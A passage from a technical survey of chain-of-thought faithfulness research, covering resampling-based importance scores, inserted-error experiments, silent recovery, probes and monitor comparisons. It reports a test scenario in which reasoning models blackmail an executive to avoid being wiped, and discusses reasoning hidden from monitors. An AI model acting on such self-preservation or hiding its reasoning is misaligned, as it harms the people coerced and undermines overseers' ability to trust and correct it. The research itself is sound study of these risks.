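D[P ‖ R] = Σ P(*a*) ln(P(*a*)/R(*a*)), summed over the possible answers *a*.

This score looks only at the sentence in position *i*, so the idea may come back later. The second score, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which it never does:

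importance++(*S*ᵢ) = D[p(*A*′ | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for every *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ p(*A*)].

Suppose the sentence is "So the country is Cambodia", and a researcher resamples 100 continuations from just before it. In 40 of them the model immediately writes an equivalent sentence, and both scores ignore these. The other 60, with invented results, divide as follows:

| Continuations | "Riel" | "Baht" |
|---|---|---|
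| Original sentence in place (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Different sentence, Cambodia named later (45) | 42 | 3 |
| Different sentence, Cambodia never named (15) | 6 | 9 |

The first score pools the 60 continuations, of which 48, or 0.8, end in "riel":

0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04.

The second uses only the 15 in which Cambodia never appears:

0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75.

The sentence hardly matters by the first score, because the model usually names the country later anyway. The second score shows that the answer changes a great deal when the country never appears in the text.

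Fifteen continuations are few, and a persistent idea might leave none, so the researchers resample repeatedly. If Cambodia reappears in the fourth sentence, they cut the chain there and let the model continue. If it reappears in the seventh, they cut again. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives, so an idea that comes back twice and then disappears has a resilience of 2.

Neither score measures only the effect of removing an idea, because the model always writes something in its place. If the nine "baht" continuations say that the temple is in Thailand, then the 0.75 reflects the effect of that false statement as well as the loss of the true one. The method also takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of average length in the experiments by Bogdan and colleagues needs about 14,400 continuations, not counting any repeated cuts.

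Macar and colleagues applied the scores to a scenario that Anthropic researchers had devised to test for harmful behaviour. The model plays an email assistant that a company plans to wipe at five o'clock. Emails in its inbox show that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail.

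Such chains often contain sentences like "My primary goal is survival", which look like the motive. These statements had the lowest resilience of any category, lasting about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat to expose him, scored higher. The simpler importance score, which removes an idea from only one position, had shown little difference between the categories. Removing the idea from the whole text changed that conclusion.

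### Text the model would have written itself

With resampling, the replacement text also comes from the model instead of the experimenter. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the reasoning before it. A sentence the experimenter writes is usually off-policy.

To compare off-policy and on-policy insertions, the researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model from blackmail by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled candidates from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

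Off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little on the whole. On-policy ones had larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. The researchers also compared the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. They repeated this on mathematics problems from the MATH collection:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect (%) | Blackmail: plan changes (%) | MATH: no effect (%) | MATH: plan changes (%) |
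|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Same model, different context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled in place | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as the others. But they changed their plans only slightly more often, so most of the local difference is that they acknowledged the on-policy sentences more. The effect on the final decision is stronger evidence, though even there the sentences may have differed in more than their origin. One handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could refer to almost anything, and the model carried on as before. A resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", referred to a particular idea in the preceding sentence, and the model dropped that idea.

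A model can react differently to off-policy text without recognising that anyone has tampered with its reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four large open models that their reasoning might have been altered and asked them to judge whether it had. The models were generally only slightly more accurate than chance (50 per cent), and no better than chance without the warning. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cautions that models are biased towards "yes" on such questions. Since half the chains were unaltered, this bias would pull the scores towards 50 per cent and could hide some ability to detect changes.

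When told what kind of edit Napa and colleagues had made, the models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time. Deletion may therefore have an advantage over crude insertion, because the model is less likely to detect the edit and behave differently in response.

When a test inserts a handwritten mistake, an unchanged answer may mean only that the model disregarded a sentence that didn't fit. Most of the mistakes that Lanham and colleagues inserted were plausible, but a mistake that seems plausible to a reader may be one the model would never make. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate or distort the influence of the text. Their evidence comes from decisions, however, and the blackmail experiment inserted doubts and questions, not false steps. On MATH, models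 ignored handwritten sentences least and resampled sentences most. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Since many editing tests use mathematics, the blackmail experiment alone doesn't justify raising their estimates of the text's influence.

An on-policy mistake is also hard to obtain, because the researcher has to resample until the model makes the error itself. If the model writes "Thailand" once in 1,000 attempts, each usable edit takes about 1,000 attempts. In practice, this limits the method to steps where the model is already somewhat uncertain, which may also be where its answer is easiest to change.

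### Hints that act through the text

A model can also depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out something that influenced it. Macar and colleagues tested a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

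They then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model progressively more of the chain, one sentence at a time, resampling 100 continuations at each step. The more of the chain the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The wording of the steps therefore carried the hint's influence even after the hint was removed. The word "Wait" also appeared 30 per cent less often in the reasoning when the prompt contained a hint, so the hint may work partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

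Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their view the model is really reasoning, rather than justifying a conclusion it has already reached, but the hint biases a series of small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to recheck a step. The gradual rise is less surprising given how the chains were selected, because any text that argues for B and ends in B should make B more likely. A comparison with unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. Even without that comparison, the experiment is evidence that the hint's influence on the answer did not act entirely outside the text.

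They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical except for the name. On average, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5 per cent of the gap in its decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of white men. This figure comes from a regression, not resampling, and the link was statistically significant for five of the eight CVs. An editing test on such chains could find that the answer depends heavily on the reasoning text, even though the text never mentions the name's influence.

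### What resampling leaves in the network

Resampling can keep an idea out of the text, but not out of the activations. If the 15 continuations that never named Cambodia had still answered "riel" 90 per cent of the time, the importance++ score would be zero. Model X, which finds the country internally, and Model Z, which associates the temple directly with the riel, could both produce that score. A high score is more informative because it shows that whatever the model could compute internally was not enough to preserve its answers in those continuations.

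The same limit applies to the statements about survival. Removing them from the chain doesn't change the prompt, which describes the planned wipe and instructs the model to consider what its situation means for pursuing its goals. The model could act on that without ever writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures examine only outputs and can't settle whether self-preservation plays a part. They expect text and internal computation to agree more often in complicated scenarios, where a model has to write down goals and conclusions to get beyond what one forward pass can do. This argument is reasonable for a plan with several steps but weaker for a motive, which the model may not need to work out at all.

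## Silent recovery and the difficulty of the task

In a silent bypass, a model leaves an inserted error such as "So the country is Thailand" uncorrected and still answers "riel". This is closer to hidden reasoning than a correction that starts with "Wait", because "riel" doesn't follow from anything in the written text.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They took school word problems that a model had solved with valid reasoning, changed one number in the reasoning, discarded everything after it and let the model continue. They checked by hand that each error would produce a wrong answer if the model followed it, so a correct answer meant the model had recovered.

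Three annotators called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or stated the correct value immediately after the error. They called it unfaithful if the correct value appeared with no visible source or after text that made no sense. By this standard, text is faithful if it gives a reasonable argument for the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is stricter because it concerns the process inside the model.

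### What changes the rate of recovery

Yee and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, they made the error either small (adding 1 to the correct number) or large (adding 101), expecting models to notice large errors more often. In the second, they gave the model reason to expect mistakes, either by replacing ten characters at random in the text before the error or by telling the model to notice and fix mistakes. The table below shows the results on GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. Each cell gives faithful and then unfaithful recoveries, as percentages of all responses.

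| Model | Error of 1 | Error of 101 | Baseline | Random characters | Told to fix mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51 / 28 | 81 / 17 | 52 / 27 | 69 / 14 | 65 / 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 / 65 | 2 / 88 | 3 / 66 | 1 / 97 | 16 / 61 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 / 29 | 7 / 72 | 1 / 41 | 1 / 52 | 4 / 38 |

The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied the evidence for the correct number. A copying error altered a number that had already appeared in the question or the reasoning. A calculation error altered a number that the reasoning had just derived. A propagated error altered a derived number in two places, so the text seemed to confirm the wrong number. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95 per cent of copying errors, 79 per cent of calculation errors and 26 per cent of propagated errors. On all four sets of problems, faithful recoveries were most common after copying errors and least common after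 propagated errors. Unfaithful recoveries followed no consistent pattern. Between copying and propagated errors, they fell from 37 to 14 per cent on GSM8K but rose from 30 to 41 per cent on another set, SVAMP.

A model can also recover from part of an error. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers twice wrote that Samantha has $123, and GPT-4 then gave Daisy $173, which follows from the error. But it went on to add $100, $125 and $173, silently restoring Samantha's correct amount, and answered $398 instead of $400. A test that checks only the final answer would count this as a failure to recover.

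Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries come from different mechanisms. They borrow the argument from neuropsychology, where an injury that damages one ability but spares another suggests that the two depend on different processes. If a single process produced both kinds of recovery, anything that helped it should increase both. But random characters made GPT-4 recover faithfully more often and unfaithfully less often, while in Claude 3 Opus nearly all the extra recoveries were unfaithful.

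However, each response can fall into only one group, so a rise in one rate can lower the other. GPT-4 recovers from 98 per cent of large errors, so more faithful recoveries there mostly mean fewer unfaithful ones. A single process could also find the correct value in every case, while a separate habit of wording determines whether the model shows its working. The results would then reflect two influences on the text but only one way of computing the answer. Large errors also raised both rates in Llama 3, although Yee and colleagues write that whatever raised one rate lowered the other. When they counted only recoveries with no visible source as unfaithful, the second experiment no longer had statistically significantly different effects on GPT-4's two rates.

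### More propagation on harder tasks

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) used a similar edit to study when a model follows or ignores its written reasoning. Jia and Mu started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step at a point a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, removed everything after it, and had the model continue.

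The researchers sorted the continuations into three types. Suppose a step reads "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8", and they change it to "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12". In a silent bypass, the model continues "So she has 8 apples total". In self-correction, it writes that the number in the problem is 3, not 7. In error propagation, it continues with 12 apples and gets the answer wrong.

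Jia and Mu tested three small models on GSM8K, MMLU's exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The accuracy figures in the table are for unedited reasoning.

| Model | Task | Accuracy (%) | Propagation (%) | Self-correction (%) | Bypass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 94.5 |
| | MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 41.5 |
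| | BBH | 57.9 | 40.9 | 21.7 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55.3 | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.7 |
| | MMLU | 40.8 | 62.8 | 29.8 | 7.5 |
| | BBH | 40.1 | 65.5 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | GSM8K | 38.5 | 5.1 | 10.9 | 83.9 |
| | MMLU | 52.4 | 2.7 | 46.0 | 51.3 |
| | BBH | 20.2 | 16.8 | 42.3 | 41.0 |

Gemma and Llama follow the error more often on tasks where they are less accurate. Lanham and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that truncation matters most on tasks where a model does badly without reasoning. A simple explanation is that a model can get past a false step only if it can work out the correct one, and on hard problems it often can't. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the difference, because Gemma on BBH and Llama on GSM8K are about equally accurate, yet Gemma follows 41 per cent of the errors and Llama 12 per cent.

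Errors inserted early were also more likely to propagate. Gemma propagated 33.5 per cent of those inserted a quarter of the way through its reasoning and 22.5 per cent of those inserted three quarters of the way through.

### Separating the task from the edit

Jia and Mu changed numbers or arithmetic operators on GSM8K, but used text edits on MMLU and BBH, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the correct one. Gemma's low propagation on GSM8K could therefore reflect weak edits rather than an easy task. To separate these explanations, they added text edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks.

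| Edit | Propagation on GSM8K (%) | Propagation on multistep arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Text | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Numerical errors spread about 16 times as often on the harder arithmetic. The size of the change made little difference. Adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it and adding 3. (Yee and colleagues found a large effect of size, but adding 101 to the small numbers in a word problem is much more conspicuous.)

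Jia and Mu then fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Task difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation that the model explained, and the type of edit for 0.8 per cent. These shares make the two effects look more separate than they are. Multistep arithmetic was the hardest of the four difficulty levels, and the analysis included only numerical edits at that level, so their large effect was counted as an effect of difficulty. In the table above, the type of edit makes a difference of 46 percentage points on multistep arithmetic, while the harder task adds only 12 points with text edits.

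The comparison within MMLU is better evidence, as Jia and Mu say, because every subject has the same four-option format and received the same edits. Gemma propagated 7.5 per cent of the errors in high-school psychology, where it was 93 per cent accurate, and 52.2 per cent in college mathematics, where it was 36 per cent accurate.

Even there, a changed answer may not mean that the model relied on the step. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so many of the college mathematics answers that Jia and Mu kept as correct may have been lucky guesses, which almost any disturbance could change. Continuations that ended in a wrong answer did reuse more of the inserted words, but both rates were low on MMLU, at 3.8 and 1.9 per cent. Inserting a harmless sentence at the same points would show how much of the propagation is due to the false content.

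The very low rate on GSM8K is also surprising given other results. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Gemma 2 27B recovered from only 12 to 16 per cent of perturbed GSM8K chains, while Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from the same family, recovered from 96 per cent in Jia and Mu's experiment. One possible reason is that 78 per cent of Jia and Mu's numerical edits on GSM8K swapped an operator. If "5 + 3 = 8" became "5 − 3 = 8", the correct total was still available to the model. But errors made by changing a number propagated only 8.6 per cent of the time, so swapped operators can't explain most of the gap. Jia and Mu also don't describe checking, as Yee and colleagues did, that each error would have changed the answer.

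### A model trained to reason

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model propagated far fewer errors than the other two, at 2.7 per cent on MMLU and 5.1 per cent on GSM8K. Unlike theirs, its rates did not follow its accuracy, which was higher on MMLU. Jia and Mu attribute the low rates partly to their filter, which kept only answers with at least four steps, and partly to reinforcement learning, which gave the model a habit of checking.

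Reinforcement learning is a doubtful explanation, because this model is distilled and Fu and colleagues did not find the benefits of reinforcement learning in distilled models.

The low propagation may also have a simpler explanation. The model thinks at length before it writes its numbered steps, and Jia and Mu edited only those steps. If the thinking stayed in the context, it probably still contained the correct result, and the model could have copied it, which would look like a bypass or a self-correction.

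### Deciding what counts as silent

Error propagation is fairly easy to recognise because the final answer is wrong. Distinguishing a bypass from a self-correction takes judgement, and Jia and Mu gave most of the unclear cases to a language model, Claude Haiku. To test the labels, they wrote four versions of its instructions and had it relabel all 15,336 continuations that were not error propagation. The share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent across the versions. The number of propagated errors could not change, because they did not relabel those continuations.

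One example shows why the labels vary so much. The inserted step wrongly evaluates "not(True)" as True. The model continues "not(True) and False = False and False = False", using the right value without mentioning the wrong one, and correctly answers False. Under the main version of the instructions, this is an implicit correction, but the human annotators labeled it a bypass. The model would also have answered correctly if it had followed the error, because "True and False" is False too.

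Two people independently labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations. They agreed with each other on 97.4 per cent, and always agreed on whether the error had propagated. Their consensus matched the published three-way label on only 76.0 per cent. Most of the mismatches were continuations published as self-corrections that the annotators judged to be bypasses, which happened for 86 of 119 self-corrections. The true rate of silent bypass is therefore probably higher than the rate in the table, especially on MMLU and BBH.

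The annotators also found that 14 of 35 sampled BBH continuations labelled as propagation had reached the correct answer. The software had misread the answer, usually by picking up a stray letter "A". In a random sample, the propagation rate on BBH was 24 per cent by human judgement and 44 per cent by the published labels. BBH still had a higher rate than MMLU (15 per cent) and GSM8K (zero), but these figures are based on only 60 continuations.

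A more basic difficulty is that researchers use "silent" for different things. Yee and colleagues would label some continuations the opposite way from Jia and Mu's annotators:

| What the model writes after the error | Yee and colleagues | Jia and Mu |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the number is wrong and corrects it | Faithful recovery | Self-correction |
| Redoes the calculation correctly without comment | Faithful recovery | Silent bypass |
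| States the correct value without comment | Faithful recovery | Silent bypass |
| Uses a correct later result that has no visible source | Unfaithful recovery | Silent bypass |

If the model writes "5 + 3 = 8" again after the false total, a monitor can read the computation that leads to the answer in the text. Jia and Mu's instructions count a correct answer reached by a completely different line of reasoning as a bypass. Their 94.5 per cent on GSM8K is therefore the share of cases in which Gemma recovered from the error without mentioning it. The share in which it computed the missing value without writing the working could be much smaller.

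### Reading the outcome from the activations

Jia and Mu also trained probes on Gemma's hidden activations just before, at and just after the edit, to predict which of the three types would follow. The best probe was right 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for always guessing the most common type.

With an earlier set of labels, based on keywords such as "wait", the probe was 99.9 per cent accurate. Those labels depended heavily on the kind of edit, so the probe had mostly learned to recognise the edit. When Jia and Mu compared a separate probe for bypass with human labels, it was right 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for always guessing "bypass". These probes recover only a modest amount of the information in the activations about what the model will do.

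Jia and Mu tested whether the probe's direction controls the model's behaviour by adding multiples of it to the model's activations at layer 21 while the model was writing. None of the 726 generations from bypass cases became errors. Error-propagation cases stayed wrong 88 to 97 per cent of the time at every steering strength, and random directions had much the same effect.

Steering along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of propagation but had almost no effect on bypasses. Jia and Mu conclude that the probes can be used to identify the type of behaviour but not to control it reliably. The null result applies only to this kind of intervention. The model may represent the missing value in directions that the probes weren't trained to find, since their labels described behaviour and not the value itself.

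Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a similar gap for errors that models make themselves. They measured their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct chain above a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). A probe on the activations scored 0.95, or 0.79 when it used only the first reasoning step. A classifier that read only the text scored 0.59. The models rated their confidence in wrong chains at 4.55 out of 5 on average, close to the 4.87 for correct ones. Yuan and colleagues could not use the probe's signal to fix the errors. A model's activations can therefore indicate an error even when its output doesn't mention the error and the model doesn't recover from it.

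### The question is still in the context

Jia and Mu make the model continue from the error instead of asking for the answer in a separate turn. They claim this keeps the model from working out the answer again from the original question. If this were true, their method would rule out one of the main explanations for an unchanged answer.

But the question remains in the context, so the model can draw on it for every token it writes. In the paper's example of self-correction, the model writes "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7", using information it could get only from the question. The silent correction, "So she has 8 apples total", could also come from the question.

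The third experiment by Yee and colleagues also suggests that models take missing values from earlier text. GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors, where the correct number still appeared in the question or the earlier reasoning. For calculation errors, the correct result was missing, but the numbers needed to work it out usually remained.

Forced continuation removes the original later steps, and it may make the model less likely to start over than a new request for the answer would. Jia and Mu report no results comparing the two formats on the same edited chains, so the size of this benefit is unknown. They acknowledge that written reasoning can accurately describe the model's computation even when the rate of bypass is high. This weakens their description of reasoning on easy tasks as "decorative".

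### Silent corrections without an edit

If models often recover silently from inserted errors, they might also do so from their own. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) searched unedited reasoning for "restoration errors", mistakes that a later step fixes without comment. They collected answers from five models without extended thinking, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on about 23,000 problems, and used another model to look for these errors.

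| Problems | Share of correct answers with a restoration error (%) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00–0.12 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.44–2.07 |
| MMLU mathematics and physics | 0.22–2.14 |

Some of the flagged cases are weak evidence of hidden reasoning. In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o wrote *y* = 2 × *y* for the number left, then *y* = 2 × 70 = 140, and reached the correct answer. But it had also written in words that he had twice as many remaining, so the first equation may have been just a notation error. In another, DeepSeek V3 calculated a negative price for a banana, wrote that the problem must contain a mistake and continued with the positive value, so its correction wasn't silent.

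Arcuschin and colleagues call the search a negative result and attribute the cases they found to models having seen the problems in training. These low rates don't contradict the high rates after an edit, because the denominators differ. An editing test measures recovery among chains that all contain an error, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all correct answers, most of which probably came from chains without one. If 1 per cent of a model's chains contained a serious error and it silently recovered from half of them, their measure would be about 0.5 per cent. Bao and colleagues' addition results are more comparable to those of editing tests, because they count correct answers among incorrect chains only.

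### Memorised answers

A model that remembers the answer to a published problem can ignore any error in the reasoning without working out the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues offer limited evidence for this. They showed that Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recall details of old problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, but they used different models and problems in their search for restoration errors.

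A better test is to change the numbers in a problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. GSM-Symbolic contains versions of GSM8K problems changed in this way. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, models recovered about as often on these versions as on the originals. QwQ-32B-Preview recovered 24 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 30 per cent on GSM-Symbolic with one kind of perturbation, and 66 and 70 per cent with another. Memorised answers therefore don't explain most of its recoveries. These figures include corrections that the model wrote out.

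Arcuschin and colleagues found a related behaviour on the 2024 Putnam problems, which the models can't have memorised because they were published after the training data ended. Some models reached correct answers through steps that did not justify them. When asked for which *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive integers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed a "careful examination" and correctly concluded that only *n* = 1 works. The model may have guessed correctly. This case differs from silent recovery because the model had no false value to correct.

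Phan and colleagues also measured silent recovery in distilled R1 models. These models gave the correct answer without correcting the inserted error in 55 to 78 per cent of cases on GSM8K, and in 41 to 59 per cent on harder competition problems. Besides hidden correction and memorised answers, they consider a third possibility, that the model ignores its thinking and solves the problem again in its final response, where R1 models usually write out a short solution. The correct working would then be visible in the full output, and the recovery would seem silent only if the thinking were examined alone.

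## Looking for the hidden computation in attributions and activations

If a model still answers "riel" after a researcher deletes the sentence about Cambodia, it may have used neighbouring text, a direct association or a repeated lookup. These involve different processes inside the network, so researchers might be able to tell them apart by taking measurements there. They can trace the answer back to words in the question, read the hidden activations, or replace some activations to see whether the answer changes.

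### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure called CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each token of the question contributes to the model's answer and to its explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. It doesn't require specially written edits.

The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In CC-SHAP, the players are the question's *N* tokens and the payoff is the probability of the model's answer. Let val(*S*) be that probability when the model can see only the tokens in the set *S*. The contribution of token *j* is the average amount by which revealing it raises the probability, over every order in which the tokens could be revealed:

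φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*!] × [val(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − val(*S*)],

summed over every set *S* that leaves out *j*. (The formula printed in the paper omits a factor of 1/*N*, which cancels in the next step.)

Suppose the question consists of just three tokens, "Angkor Wat", "country" and "currency", and the probability of "riel" varies as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Visible tokens | Probability of "riel" |
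|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Angkor Wat | 0.12 |
| country | 0.00 |
| currency | 0.06 |
| Angkor Wat, country | 0.12 |
| Angkor Wat, currency | 0.84 |
| country, currency | 0.06 |
| All three | 0.90 |

Three tokens can appear in six orders. "Angkor Wat" comes first in two of them and adds 0.12. It comes second after "country" in one, adding 0.12, and second after "currency" in another, adding 0.78. It comes last in two and adds 0.84. Its Shapley value is therefore

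(2 × 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.78 + 2 × 0.84) / 6 = 0.47.

The same calculation gives 0.02 for "country" and 0.41 for "currency". Dividing each value by the sum of their absolute values, 0.90, gives shares of 0.52, 0.02 and 0.46.

The explanation has many tokens, so the researcher repeats the calculation for each one and averages the shares. If the averages are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the last step is to take the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions:

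(0.52 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.46 × 0.20) / (√(0.52² + 0.02² + 0.46²) × √(0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20²)) ≈ 0.84.

Real questions have far too many subsets to try all of them, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample subsets at random. One example takes about four minutes.

On three tasks, the average scores for the 11 models' chains of thought ranged from only −0.21 to 0.35. The scores varied little between repeated runs, which is an advantage over the editing tests. GPT-2 had the highest score, on a task where the model chooses which of two statements makes no sense, but its accuracy there was 49 per cent, no better than guessing. A high score therefore does not require competent reasoning.

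Parcalabescu and Frank argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the question's tokens contribute to it in much the same way as they contribute to the answer. This condition may be too strict. A model needs the temple's name to write "Angkor Wat is in Cambodia" but hardly needs the word "currency", whereas it needs both to answer the question. An accurate explanation could therefore score well below 1 on their measure of this similarity.

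They still call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency because it compares how two outputs depend on the same input but doesn't show how the model processes it. In the example, Cambodia has no Shapley value because the question never names it. A model that identifies the country before the currency and one that associates the temple directly with the riel could depend on the same words in the same proportions, and CC-SHAP would then give them the same score.

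### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A probe is trained to predict the model's eventual answer from activations inside the network. If it can do this for questions it wasn't trained on, at a point where the text names no answer, the activations contain information that a reader of the text doesn't have.

*Reasoning Theater* compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought: using a probe, forcing the model to answer immediately, and using a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the model had settled on, if any. The main models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. The test used 528 mostly recall-based questions from a corrected version of MMLU and 157 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

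Probes that read a single token's activations did little better than chance, probably because no one token reliably holds the answer. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which combine the activations of all tokens so far and learn how much weight to give each one. They trained these probes on chains cut at random points so one probe could be used anywhere in a chain.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were already accurate at the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently two methods improved as the chain went on, with 0 meaning that they improved at the same rate:

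| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe predicted its final answer with more than 90 per cent confidence from the beginning. The contrast with harder questions is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, where the difference on GPQA-Diamond is still about half that on MMLU.

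Some of the gap on MMLU comes from the task given to each method. The monitor had to report a conclusion that the text had reached, while the probe only had to forecast one, and a forecast can be right before the model has decided anything. The forced answers are stronger evidence because they show that the model could already produce the answer. So does the researchers' experiment with stopping early. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU once the probe was 95 per cent confident, they kept 97 per cent of its accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. With a threshold of 80 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, they kept the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80 and 30 per cent.)

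The later text isn't always for show. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. Reconsideration, backtracking or sudden realisations appeared in 2.0 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's steps in those chains and 4.5 per cent in the others. The researchers conclude that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. But the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in confidence is too strong for rates that differ by a factor of about two.

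In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's answer in its activations before it wrote any reasoning. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt for questions the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for questions it went on to answer "no". They then checked how closely the activations for new questions matched the resulting direction.

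| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

The answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where written reasoning also helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65 to 90 per cent.

Cox and colleagues also edited the reasoning of the same models. Replacing the chain with dots changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on the task about anachronisms, where the answer could be read before the reasoning and usually stayed the same without it, a misleading chain changed more than half of the answers in every model. A model can evidently follow an inserted error even when it did not need its own reasoning.

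Other models also settle on an answer and write it at different times. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared the two step by step in nine models on seven benchmarks and found that they matched on only 61.9 per cent of steps on average.

None of these probes shows how the model reached its answer. A probe trained to predict "riel" may succeed whether the model looked up Cambodia or used a direct association.

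### Where an error does most damage

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* combined edits with internal measurements to find out how the influence of a step depends on its position. The researchers cut each chain off after the corrupted step and measured the model's preference for the correct answer. This preference is a difference in logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities:

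LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / *S*.

*S* is the typical spread of the model's logits, and dividing by it makes models easier to compare. The effect of the edit is the percentage fall in this margin:

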